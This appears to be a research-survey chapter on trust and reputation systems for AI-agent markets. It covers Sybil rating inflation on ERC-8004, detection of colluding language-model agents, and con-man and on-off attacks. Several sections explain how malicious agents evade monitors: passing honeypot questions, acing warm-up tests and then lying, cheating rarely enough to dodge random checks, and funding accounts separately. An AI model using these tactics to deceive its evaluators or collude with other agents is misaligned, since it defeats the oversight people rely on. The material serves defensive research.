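Colluders who want their ratings to count need accounts that look like ordinary customers. Designers disagree about whether these accounts can be told apart from real customers. Some think coordination leaves traces, such as accounts funded from one source or agents that always back each other, and they build detectors to find them. Others expect a patient attacker to imitate honest agents well enough to pass any detector, so they try to limit what colluders can gain or make collusion more expensive, without having to identify the colluders.

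One person can run many accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person.

### ERC-8004's open registries

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard mentioned earlier, has produced a large public record of ratings. It sets up three registries on each blockchain:

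- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which the owner can transfer, with a link to a file that describes the agent's services.
- The reputation registry lets any account rate an agent with a number and two free-text tags, such as "uptime". Only the agent's own owner and operators may not rate it.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

The standard went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong and colleagues, covers every registration and rating up to May 13. By then, owners had registered 173,473 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. The researchers found no validation registry in use on any of the three chains, so a trustor could rely only on the ratings.

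The reputation registry has no official score. A trustor chooses which raters and tags to include and gets a plain average. A rating can be any number from −10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack, but inflating an average would still be cheap. Raising an average from m to a threshold τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent needed one, which costs 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base with traceable income had received 70 cents, about 259 times as much.

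### Tracing raters to a common funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for colluders by tracing who first funded each rater's account, since a new blockchain account can't submit a rating until someone sends it coins to pay the fee. They then traced each funder's own first funder and grouped the raters that led back to the same source, so if A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C belong to one group. The researchers also linked raters on different blockchains that had the same funder, and left out funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain).

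The table shows what this test flagged and what happened when the researchers removed the flagged ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
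| Median change in score for agents with both kinds of rating | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 raters wrote 96% of the ratings. On that chain and on Base, removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents with no score.

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings were concentrated on agents a customer might hire. Among agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81% had flagged ratings. Of these, 144 also had unflagged ratings, and removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points.

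Some of the largest groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

The 15.9 points probably don't measure inflation alone, because the averages mix incompatible scales. Some raters use the tag "reachable" and enter 1 for yes. If a flagged account gives an agent 100 and an honest monitor gives it a 1 for "reachable", the average is 50.5. Removing the flagged rating lowers the score to 1, although the monitor's rating was favorable. Of Ethereum's 3,058 ratings, 268 were tagged "reachable", and most of those had a value of 1.

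The funding test can also flag honest raters, since a company may pay the fees for all its monitoring accounts, and thousands of strangers may withdraw their first coins from the same exchange. Bulk distribution is common on these blockchains. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues call their groups "candidate" campaigns, and nobody can calculate the test's error rate without a list of known colluders.

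An attacker that knows about the test can evade it by funding each account from a different source. This takes more work, but software can do most of it. Raters already copy another sign of an honest customer, the proof of payment that a rating can include and that the registry doesn't verify. On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings with such a proof (92.6%) came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings with no evidence of any dealing.

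The researchers' recommendations draw on both sides of the dispute. They want the registry to group raters by funder and cap each group's influence. They also want it to use a median instead of an average, require a verifiable transaction behind each rating, and make influence cost more when more money depends on the score.

### Colluders in conversation

Agents that talk to one another leave more evidence than accounts that only submit numbers. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, studied teams of five language-model agents that discuss a question for up to three rounds. Two of the five were malicious and used one of three strategies:

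- In false consensus, they keep endorsing each other's wrong answer and question anyone who disagrees.
- In targeted suppression, they keep attacking one honest agent, whether or not it is right, until the others stop listening to it.
- In group exclusion, they reject whatever the other three say, so that the team can't settle on an answer.

The table compares these with two attacks in which the malicious agents acted separately. It shows how often each attack made the team choose a wrong answer, averaged over five sets of 100 questions in maths, general knowledge and programming.

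| Model | Better of the two separate attacks | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

Coordination helped the attackers in every case, but by less than a point for targeted suppression on the largest model.

GroupGuard tries to catch the pair as follows:

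1. An auditor agent reads every message and records whether it supports another agent, questions one, or only gives information.
2. The system builds a network from these records and looks for small groups whose members support one another heavily.
3. It gives each group a suspicion score. For false consensus, this is a weighted average of how strongly the members support one another and how strongly they question dissenters. For group exclusion, the second part is the share of outsiders they question.
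4. For targeted suppression, it looks for a victim: an agent that receives unusually many attacks, mostly from the same few agents, while its share of support falls sharply.
5. Suspects then answer "honeypot" questions, whose multiple-choice options range from honest to malicious. The researchers chose these questions in simulations, keeping the ones that best separated attackers from honest agents.
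6. The system cuts off all messages from agents that fail.

GroupGuard's detection accuracy averaged between 71% and 88%, depending on the model and the attack. This was within 2.4 percentage points of G-Safeguard, a GNN detector that, unlike GroupGuard, needs labelled training data.

The network of support contributed little to the detector's accuracy. Under false consensus, it was only 63.4% accurate by itself, and adding the honeypot questions raised this to 83.2%. If these figures count agents, a detector that called every agent honest would score 60%, because three of the five agents are honest.

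Honeypots catch attackers that take the bait, so an attacker instructed to lie about one topic and answer everything else honestly would probably pass. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that colluders might imitate normal conversation to avoid the monitoring, but didn't test this.

If the malicious agents stop endorsing each other to evade the monitor, they lose much of the benefit of working together. With DeepSeek, their success rate would fall from 46.4% towards the 31.6% of the separate attacks. A detector can therefore reduce the damage even from colluders it never catches. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate would fall by only about seven points, because the separate attacks already worked almost as well.

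### Giving less weight to popularity

A defender can also skip the question of who is colluding and discount the evidence that colluders can easily make among themselves. Popularity is an example, since agents can call one another as often as they like. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking called AgentRank-UC that computes two scores with random walks like PageRank's. The usage score x depends on who calls whom and how often. The competence score y depends on the results that callers report, including success, quality, speed, cost and risk. The final score is proportional to

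x<sup>p</sup> × y<sup>1−p</sup>

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usage. With p = 0.5, an agent with a usage score of 0.04 and a competence score of 0.01 gets 0.02, while a plain average would give 0.025. The formula penalizes agents that are popular but perform badly.

In a simulation of 36 rounds, a group of 5 to 10 mediocre Sybil agents mostly called one another. The table shows the group's final share of the total score and the true competence of the ten best-ranked agents outside the group. The ranges cover three types of task.

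| Ranking | Sybil group's share of the score | Competence of the top ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Combined | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |

If there were 100 agents, as in the paper's other experiments, the group's equal share would be 5% to 10%. The combined ranking resisted the group better than usage alone but worse than competence alone, so in this test adding the usage score only helped the attackers.

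The simulation also drew every result from the agent's true ability, so the Sybils could inflate their usage but not their apparent competence. Real colluders would report every call to one another as a perfect success. The design includes signed reports and random audits of 1% to 5% of caller and trustee pairs, but the simulation didn't test whether these would catch false reports.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove a limit on the group's share of the final score, again assuming that its competence score is not manipulated. The limit can be very loose. Suppose ten of 100 agents are Sybils, all agents have equal starting weights, p is 0.5, the group has 9% of the competence score, and the usage walk follows calls 85% of the time. The formula then allows the group up to 88% of the final score.

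### A good record in the wrong skill

Attackers can mislead a trustor even when a program verifies every result. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang study trust scores kept separately for each skill. They used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and phone calls. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for always using the best agent overall.

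Most agents have few results in any one skill, so the trustor also uses results from related skills. The score for a skill is a weighted average of the agent's results, with a weight of 1 for results in that skill and a smaller weight β, here 0.1, for results in related ones. An honest agent that averages 0.7 on 10 phone tasks and 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks gets a phone score of (7 + 0.1 × 18) / (10 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.73.

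An attacker that has never tried a phone task completes one easy note-taking task perfectly. Its phone score is (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1, so it gets the next phone task. The result is the same for any number of note-taking tasks and any β above zero, because both cancel out.

Xia and Wang tried this attack on the real results. The gap in true ability between the best agent and the one chosen for phone tasks rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack also worked after whitewashing, and for up to six Sybils that shared 24 note-taking tasks. It failed for an attacker that had also done some phone tasks, because its real failures counted against it.

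Several obvious defences don't help:

- Limiting the number of borrowed results fails because one is enough.
- Borrowing only between skills that really go together fails because honest agents that are good at note-taking do tend to be good at phone tasks. The correlation is 0.86.
- A detector that looks for a perfect record in one skill and none in the target skill found every attacker with no false alarms, but flagging an agent changes nothing unless the trustor acts on the flag.

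The defence that worked was a rule against borrowing for any agent with no results in the target skill. It cut the gap from 0.94 back to 0 without affecting the honest agents. An attacker can get around the rule by trying one phone task and failing. To overtake the honest agent in the example, it then needs 28 perfect note-taking tasks, which give (0.1 × 28) / (0.1 × 28 + 1), or 0.74. The rule therefore raises the number of tasks the attack needs from one to 29. It also makes a limit on borrowing useful again, because if borrowed results could never count for more than one direct result, this attacker's score could not exceed 0.5.

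### Anduin: charging colluders for every link

Designers who prefer to limit colluders' gains usually start from maximum flow, under which a group's score can't exceed the trust that honest agents have placed in it. In *Anduin* (2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at the payments company Circle apply the idea to payments instead of ratings. They use data from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request when making it. The data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, from March to August 2026, with a total value of $6.1 million and a median payment of one cent.

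Anduin follows chains of three payments to score a provider that the buyer has never used. The buyer has paid a provider, another customer has paid that same provider, and that customer has also paid the new one. The capacity of each link is the amount paid. An attacker can create customers and have them pay its own provider, which costs only network fees because the attacker gets the money back. To connect those customers to the buyer, however, the attacker must pay a provider that the buyer already uses, and it does not get that money back.

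Plain maximum flow ranked providers poorly. No provider can score more than the buyer has spent in total, so for 78% of buyers, many good candidates reached that ceiling and tied. Ramji and colleagues therefore added two relaxed versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $5. One customer has paid $9 each to the weather service and a new provider, and a second customer has paid $2 to each.

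- Under the strict version, both customers share the buyer's $5 of capacity, so the new provider scores 5.
- Under the summed version, each customer gets its own copy of the $5. The first contributes 5 and the second 2, for a score of 7.
- Under the amplified version, the customers pool the two copies, which makes $10 of capacity. They could carry 11 between them, so the score is 10.

The researchers computed scores from 90 days of payments and tested them on 813 buyers who each paid an established provider for the first time in the next 30 days. They measured how often each method ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates. They also added an attacker's provider to the data and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to put it at the top of all 813 lists. They compared the results with collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method that counts how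 many customers the known and new providers share.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's real choice first | Cost of first place on all lists | Cost of a top-25 place on all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |

The amplified version predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering, and first place cost the attacker about 23 times as much. The $8,259 is 20% of the $41,331 the 813 buyers had spent.

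In exchange, the relaxed versions give up the strict version's ceiling on scores, which is the buyer's own past spending. Every further dollar an attacker pays to the buyer's usual providers can add a dollar to its score, without limit. The relaxed versions also make the lower places cheaper, as the last column shows. First place still costs the most under the amplified version, because honest providers' scores rise too.

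The 20% figure hides large differences between buyers. One buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. If the buyer then moved 3% of its spending to the attacker over the next 90 days, the attacker would take in $378.

An attack also costs less if the attacker needs the services it pays for. A company that already buys from the weather service has the necessary link and can promote its own provider for the price of the fees.

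The test covers a small part of the market. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period later chose an established provider that was new to them, and a buyer with no past payments gets no scores.

### When honest agents deal with attackers

Ramji and colleagues prove that no attacker can score more than it has paid to outside providers, but the proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses and that no honest customer in the chains has paid the attacker's new provider.

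If the attacker owns the weather service in the example, the guarantee fails. The attacker can create 100 Sybil customers and have each pay $5 to the weather service and $5 to its new provider. It loses only the 200 network fees of about 1.7 cents each, or $3.40 in total. The new provider then scores 500 under either relaxed version. Under the strict version it scores 5, because the ceiling depends only on what the buyer has spent.

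Honest agents may buy from colluding sellers even when the evidence against those sellers is visible. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language-model agents. One operator secretly ran three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When buyers could see ratings, the operator took less than 5% of the revenue with three fake sellers and 10% to 17% with nine. The fake sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. A setup that made buyers more sceptical cut the operator's share by about 30% when the operator ran six sellers.

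Purchases like these would weaken Anduin because it treats a payment as a sign of approval. A customer that pays $9 for a worthless service adds as much capacity as a satisfied one.

*AgentValve*, a design by Zhang, Luo and Kate, adds feedback to the payments. Each payment reserves capacity on every link between buyer and seller. The capacity is released if the buyer is satisfied and permanently removed if it reports a bad result. If two honest agents have each extended $10 of trust to an attacker's group, honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk with the group at one time, however many identities it has. Stannat and colleagues had proposed such a group-wide limit for shared work. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybils.

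A malicious buyer can also abuse bad reports by paying honest sellers and then complaining, which destroys the capacity along the route. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the number of links in a route. If the cap is four, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents. Its designers built attacks that reached this maximum.

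Approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is little for a $20 job but at least four times the median x402 payment. An attacker can also raise its limit by doing honest work first, as it can under plain maximum flow.

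## Can a record of good conduct predict the next act?

Anduin and AgentValve, like every other method that rewards honest work, let an attacker gain more by doing honest work first. On-off and delayed attacks exploit this. The attacker's record is accurate, so neither filters for false ratings nor the GNN tests of intermittent bad-mouthing address these attacks.

Suppose two agents have each done 50 good jobs. One is honest, and the other plans to cheat on job 51. Their records are identical, so any score computed from the records is the same for both, whether it comes from a formula or a neural network. No such score can prevent the first cheat. Trust models differ in how many more cheats they allow and how they treat honest agents that make mistakes.

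### What forgetting changes

With a Beta score and no forgetting, a trustee with 50 good acts and no bad ones scores 51/52, or 0.98. After s bad acts its score is 51/(52 + s), so it takes 51 bad acts to bring the score below 0.5. For a trustee with 5,000 good acts, it takes 5,001.

Suppose the trustor multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome. The count of good acts is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10, however long the record. The table shows what happens when the trustee turns bad after 50 good acts.

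| Bad acts | Good count | Bad count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.48 |

With forgetting, seven bad acts are enough to bring the score below 0.5, instead of 51. But one good act then raises it to 0.52, and 13 raise it above 0.8. Without forgetting, the trustee that cheated 51 times would need 157 good acts to get back to 0.8.

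Forgetting also does little against a steady on-off attack. Suppose a trustor accepts any trustee with a score above 0.7. Without forgetting, a trustee can cheat in almost 30% of its dealings in the long run. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it can cheat in every fifth dealing indefinitely, since its score is still 0.71 right after each cheat.

A smaller forgetting factor makes the score react faster, but it also makes the score fall further after an accidental failure. With a factor of 0.5, the counts add up to at most 2, so even a perfect trustee scores no more than 0.75, and one failure drops it to 0.5. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) derives an exact formula for the error of a Beta score with forgetting. The formula assumes that the trustee's conduct follows a hidden Markov model, in which the trustee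 switches at random between states that nobody can observe directly. This assumption does not hold for an attacker that watches its own score and chooses its conduct accordingly.

*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) simulated an on-off attacker that corrupts a network's data. A plain average of past conduct reacted late to the attacks. An average weighted toward recent conduct detected them quickly, but it also let the attacker's reputation recover quickly during pauses. At several points in the simulation, both averages rated the data as usable during an attack.

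### The con-man attack

A common remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) calls a model resistant to on-off attacks if bad acts lower trust by more than the same number of good acts raise it. But an attacker can offset the lost trust by doing more good acts than bad ones.

Salehi-Abari and White (2009), in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, study a "con-man" that behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They tested it on an early rule by Yu and Singh, in which trust T starts at 0 and runs from −1 to 1. With a gain of 0.05 and a penalty of −0.5, the rule works as follows when trust is positive:

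after a good act: T + 0.05(1 − T)

after a bad act: (T − 0.5) / (1 − min(T, 0.5))

If T is at least 0.5, the second formula simplifies to 2T − 1, so a bad act doubles the distance from full trust, from 1 − T to 2(1 − T). A good act multiplies that distance by 0.95. A cycle of n good acts and one bad act therefore multiplies it by 2 × 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 1.03 for 13 good acts and 0.98 for 14. A con-man that behaves well at least 14 times between cheats climbs towards full trust, even though the penalty is ten times the gain.

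With 20 good acts per cycle, the con-man's trust falls from 0.64 to 0.28 after its first cheat, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 after its tenth. The penalty for cheating shrinks as trust grows.

Salehi-Abari and White ran five con-men against each of three models for 400 interactions. The table shows the results, with all trust values on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Good acts per cheat | Yu and Singh: judged trustworthy in the end? | Regret: trust settles at | FIRE: lowest trust |
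|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | No | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The Regret values are almost exactly the plain average of the ratings, which were 1 for a good act and −1 for a cheat. Regret gives recent ratings more weight, but this hardly matters when the same pattern keeps repeating. FIRE discounts old ratings faster, so each cheat lowers its trust scores more. Even so, its scores for the patient con-men never fell below about 0.7, and they rose close to 1 between cheats.

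These results could have depended on the chosen settings, so Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved more general ones in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*. Under Yu and Singh's rule, a con-man needs ln(1 + β)/ln(1 − α) good acts to make up for each cheat, where α is the gain and β the penalty. For the settings above this is 13.5, whatever positive level of trust the con-man wants to return to. The number is finite for every choice of gain and penalty. With a Beta score, the con-man needs T/(1 − T) good acts per cheat to keep a score of T, so nine are enough to hold 0.9.

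A con-man facing Regret or a Beta score doesn't need to know any of the model's settings. Against FIRE and Yu and Singh's rule, it needs the settings to calculate the smallest number of good acts required, but without them it can do more than necessary to be safe.

A score of 95% is accurate for an agent that behaves well 20 times out of 21, but it misleads buyers if the agent cheats on the expensive sales. If the con-man makes 20 honest sales of $5 and then takes $500 without delivering, it has honoured 95% of its sales but only 17% of their total value. Weighting each outcome by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, would reveal this only after the large sale.

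### A penalty that grows with each cheat

Salehi-Abari and White explain their repair with two bakers, Carol and Alice, who buy flour from the same mill. Each orders 50 kilograms a day and doubles her order after ten good shipments, and the mill then sends bad flour. Carol goes back to 50 kilograms and starts again, so the mill can cheat her every 11 days. Alice cuts her order to 40 kilograms and requires twice as many good shipments before she raises it. She cuts the order by another 10 kilograms each time the mill cheats, and after five cycles she cancels the contract.

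In the repaired version of Yu and Singh's rule, every cheat changes the gain and the penalty:

new α = α(1 − |β|)

new β = β − (|T|/e)(1 + β)

The gain shrinks, and the penalty moves closer to −1. Good conduct slowly restores the gain but never the penalty. In the same 400 interactions, this rule gave all five con-men low trust, though it took longer to catch the more patient ones. By the end, the con-man with 20 good acts per cheat faced a gain of 0.00005 and a penalty of −0.999. Starting from a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of −0.2 led to nearly the same final values.

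The 2010 proofs cover a simpler version, in which the gain never recovers. They show that each cheat takes more good acts to make up for than the last, with no upper limit. Suppose the gain starts at 0.05 and the penalty at −0.5, and each cheat moves the penalty a tenth of the way to −1. The con-man then needs 32 good acts to make up for the first cheat, 80 for the second and about 221 for the third. If the gain and penalty stayed fixed, it would need 14 each time. The con-man can always regain the lost trust, but the number of good acts required soon makes cheating not worthwhile.

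*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) also uses a penalty that grows with the number of bad acts. In its tests, an attacker got about the same score whether its good phase or its bad phase came last. A rival model that favoured recent evidence gave different scores for the two orders.

A growing penalty also hits honest agents that are unreliable. If an honest agent's connection fails in one job out of 21, its record looks the same as the patient con-man's, so the repaired rule treats the two alike. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, look for a way to let sensors regain trust while distinguishing temporary errors from disguised attacks. This can work only if accidents leave a different pattern from attacks, and an attacker that knows what pattern accidents are expected to leave can try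 to copy it.

The repaired rule also relies on a trustor's own dealings with the trustee. If trustors don't share their experience, a con-man in a large market can cheat each of them once and never face the larger penalties.

### Sellers that plan ahead

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested how much money such strategies earn. They simulated a market for 1,000 days with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random in half their sales, and 250 that followed a cheating strategy. Everyone charged the same prices. A seller earned 25% of the price on an honest sale and the full price on a dishonest one, because it sent nothing. Cheating therefore earned more than honest selling with just over a quarter as many sales.

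Conditions otherwise favoured the trust systems. Every buyer reported honestly, and every buyer could read all the reports. But buyers paid in advance and learned whether a seller had cheated only 14 days later. Kerr and Cohen tried these strategies:

- Value imbalance: the seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones, while keeping enough honest sales to protect its reputation.
- Reputation lag: the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, and then opens a new account. Most of its victims pay before the first complaint arrives.
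- Re-entry: the seller cheats from the first day and replaces each account after a while.
- Proliferation: the seller offers the same goods through many accounts. Buyers choose at random between equally rated sellers, so a seller with nine accounts beats a rival with one account 90% of the time. It need not cheat anyone.

The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's profit, over the second half of the simulation. In Tran and Cohen's system, a buyer learns only from its own purchases. In Basic Trunits, a seller must set aside units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale, and loses them if it cheats.

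| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| All except proliferation | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

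Most of the systems pass the usual test against random cheating, but each fails against some form of planned cheating. The Beta score and TRAVOS did withstand reputation lag, a delayed attack after which the cheats switch to new accounts. The cheats succeeded the first time, but by the second cycle buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to the new accounts. Re-entry worked better, partly because the cheats who used it advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, so buyers kept running into them and seldom found the honest sellers.

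TRAVOS did much worse than the plain Beta score against value imbalance. Its buyers ignore raters once they have enough experience of their own, so each buyer had to discover a seller's change of conduct itself, even though all the reports in this market were true. Basic Trunits handled value imbalance well because a large sale puts more trust at risk, but cheats could re-enter under new accounts and use up the starting allowance that each one received.

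The cheats in the last row didn't know which trust system the buyers used. They ran several strategies at once through separate accounts, and when a strategy failed, its account went unused. Kerr and Cohen didn't tune the settings either.

The exact percentages depend on a harsh market in which two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, new accounts were free and buyers had no refunds. Kerr and Cohen reply that profitable cheating would attract more cheats, so a trust system should still work when cheats are common. An entry fee would reduce the profits from re-entry but wouldn't stop value imbalance, which doesn't need new accounts.

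### Three learners against a delayed attack

A learned defence might detect a planned attack that a fixed formula misses. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* compared three kinds of reinforcement learner in a simulated network of 16 devices, about five of them malicious. One learner looked up its actions in a table, another used a deep Q-network like Palit's, and the multi-agent version gave every device its own learner.

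Each device had a Beta trust score, which the learners did not compute. The score started from eight imaginary good acts and eight imaginary bad ones. A confirmed malicious act added bad evidence and also shrank the good evidence, so trust was already harder to build than to lose. The network chose delegates, the devices that approve transactions, by drawing a random number from each device's Beta distribution and choosing the devices with the highest numbers. A learner's only choices were to cut the share of devices that became delegates by 10%, raise it by 10% or leave it unchanged.

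The researchers flagged a device if its trust score was below 0.45. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged devices that are malicious with the share of malicious devices that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Attack | Table | Deep Q-network | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, random disruption | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Collusion | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
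| Attackers that learn | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conflicting messages and Sybils | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delayed | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Multi-agent learning did best against collusion. The size of its lead is uncertain because the paper gives the deep Q-network's result as 0.68 in some places and 0.62 in another, and every experiment used the same random seed. The table-based learner was close to useless against two of the attacks, scoring 0.50 when flagging all 16 devices would score 0.48.

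In the delayed attack, the malicious devices behaved perfectly for 25 training episodes and then attacked together. All three learners ended far below the 0.48 that comes from flagging every device, and none recovered in the remaining 75 episodes. The malicious devices kept their high scores, while the honest devices' scores fell below the threshold.

This happened partly because the attackers also pushed down the scores of honest devices when they could have only started behaving badly, so the experiment combines a delayed attack with bad-mouthing. The learners could not correct a score directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a learned trust score could detect a trustee that has started behaving badly.

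The learners' rewards and part of their input also came from knowing which devices were malicious, information a real network couldn't provide. The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.8 to 1.0 during the first 25 episodes, when the malicious devices were behaving like honest ones. Conduct alone can't explain these scores, so either other information gave the malicious devices away or the measure counted dormant attackers as honest.

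### Gaming the warm-up questions

Teams of language-model agents can learn whom to trust much faster if their owner tests them. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* put one attacker in a team that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The attacker defended a wrong answer as if it believed it. The attack success rate was the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions the team got right without an attacker.

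Before the discussions, the owner squared each agent's accuracy on ten warm-up questions to get its trust score, so an agent with eight right answers got 0.64. During the discussions, each message included its sender's score, and agents had instructions to treat these scores as the main factor in their decision.

An attacker that knows which questions are the warm-up can answer them all correctly and score 1, higher than any honest agent that missed one. The table shows the average attack success rate over two sets of questions and several team structures.

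| Trust scores | Attacker in warm-up | Ministral-3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No warm-up | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Fixed after warm-up | Answers wrongly | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Fixed after warm-up | Answers correctly | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Warm-up and later checks | Answers correctly | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

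Fixed scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. Against one that waited before lying, they were worse than no scores, and the attacker's success rate was 0.61 to 0.95 on four of the models and 0.46 on MiniMax. GPT-OSS went from the hardest model to mislead without trust scores to the easiest with them. It presumably followed its instructions well, including the instruction to rely on a score that the attacker had earned.

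In the last row, the owner followed the short test by checking the agents' answers on a random 20% of the later questions and adjusting the scores each time. This cut the attacker's success rate on GPT-OSS from 0.95 to 0.15, and the highest rate on any model was 0.36, on Ministral. However, on three of the five models (GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax), the attacker still succeeded more often than against a team with no trust scores.

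The checks require the owner to already know the answers to a fifth of the questions or find them out some other way. They worked against an attacker that lied on every question after the warm-up, but an attacker that lies only once has an 80% chance of not being checked on that question. If it lies ten times, its chance of escaping every check is 11%.

Researchers tried similar hidden tests earlier in intrusion detection networks, whose members warn one another of attacks. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks* lists two assumptions behind these tests: nodes cannot tell a test from an ordinary message, and malicious nodes always lie. An on-off attacker breaks the second assumption, and it breaks both if it can recognize the tests.

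### Fast reaction, forgiveness and memory

Converting Yu and Singh's trust values to run from 0 to 1 puts the worked examples on one scale. Each trustee in the table starts with 50 good acts and then cheats until its score falls below 0.5. The repaired rule is the simpler version from the 2010 proofs, with the same settings as before.

| Rule | Cheats until the score is below 0.5 | Good acts to return to 0.8 |
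|---|---|---|
| Beta score, no forgetting | 51 | 157 |
| Beta score, forgetting factor 0.9 | 7 | 13 |
| Yu and Singh | 4 | 22 |
| Yu and Singh, repaired | 3 | about 233 |

The Beta score without forgetting keeps a long history and changes slowly. Forgetting makes it change faster but erases past cheating as readily as past good conduct. The repaired rule responds quickly and keeps past cheating in the score, so lost trust is hard to regain. An honest agent whose server goes down for three jobs would also need about 233 good jobs to recover.

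A designer can't remove this conflict, because the trustor sees the same three failures in both cases. The right balance depends on how often honest agents fail and how much damage a single cheat can do. Where honest failures are common, forgetting is reasonable if the trustor keeps each job small to limit its losses. Where one bad act could be ruinous, even the strictest rule in the table reacts too late, so the trustor has to check the act itself, as MiniRep does when it marks an answer before counting the vote.

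A trust score with a strict memory also requires identities that are hard to replace. Under Yu and Singh's rule, a new account starts at 0.5 on the converted scale and reaches 0.8 after 18 good acts. A con-man that needs 233 good acts to return to 0.8 on its old account would do better to open a new one, unless opening it takes more effort than the 215 good acts it saves.

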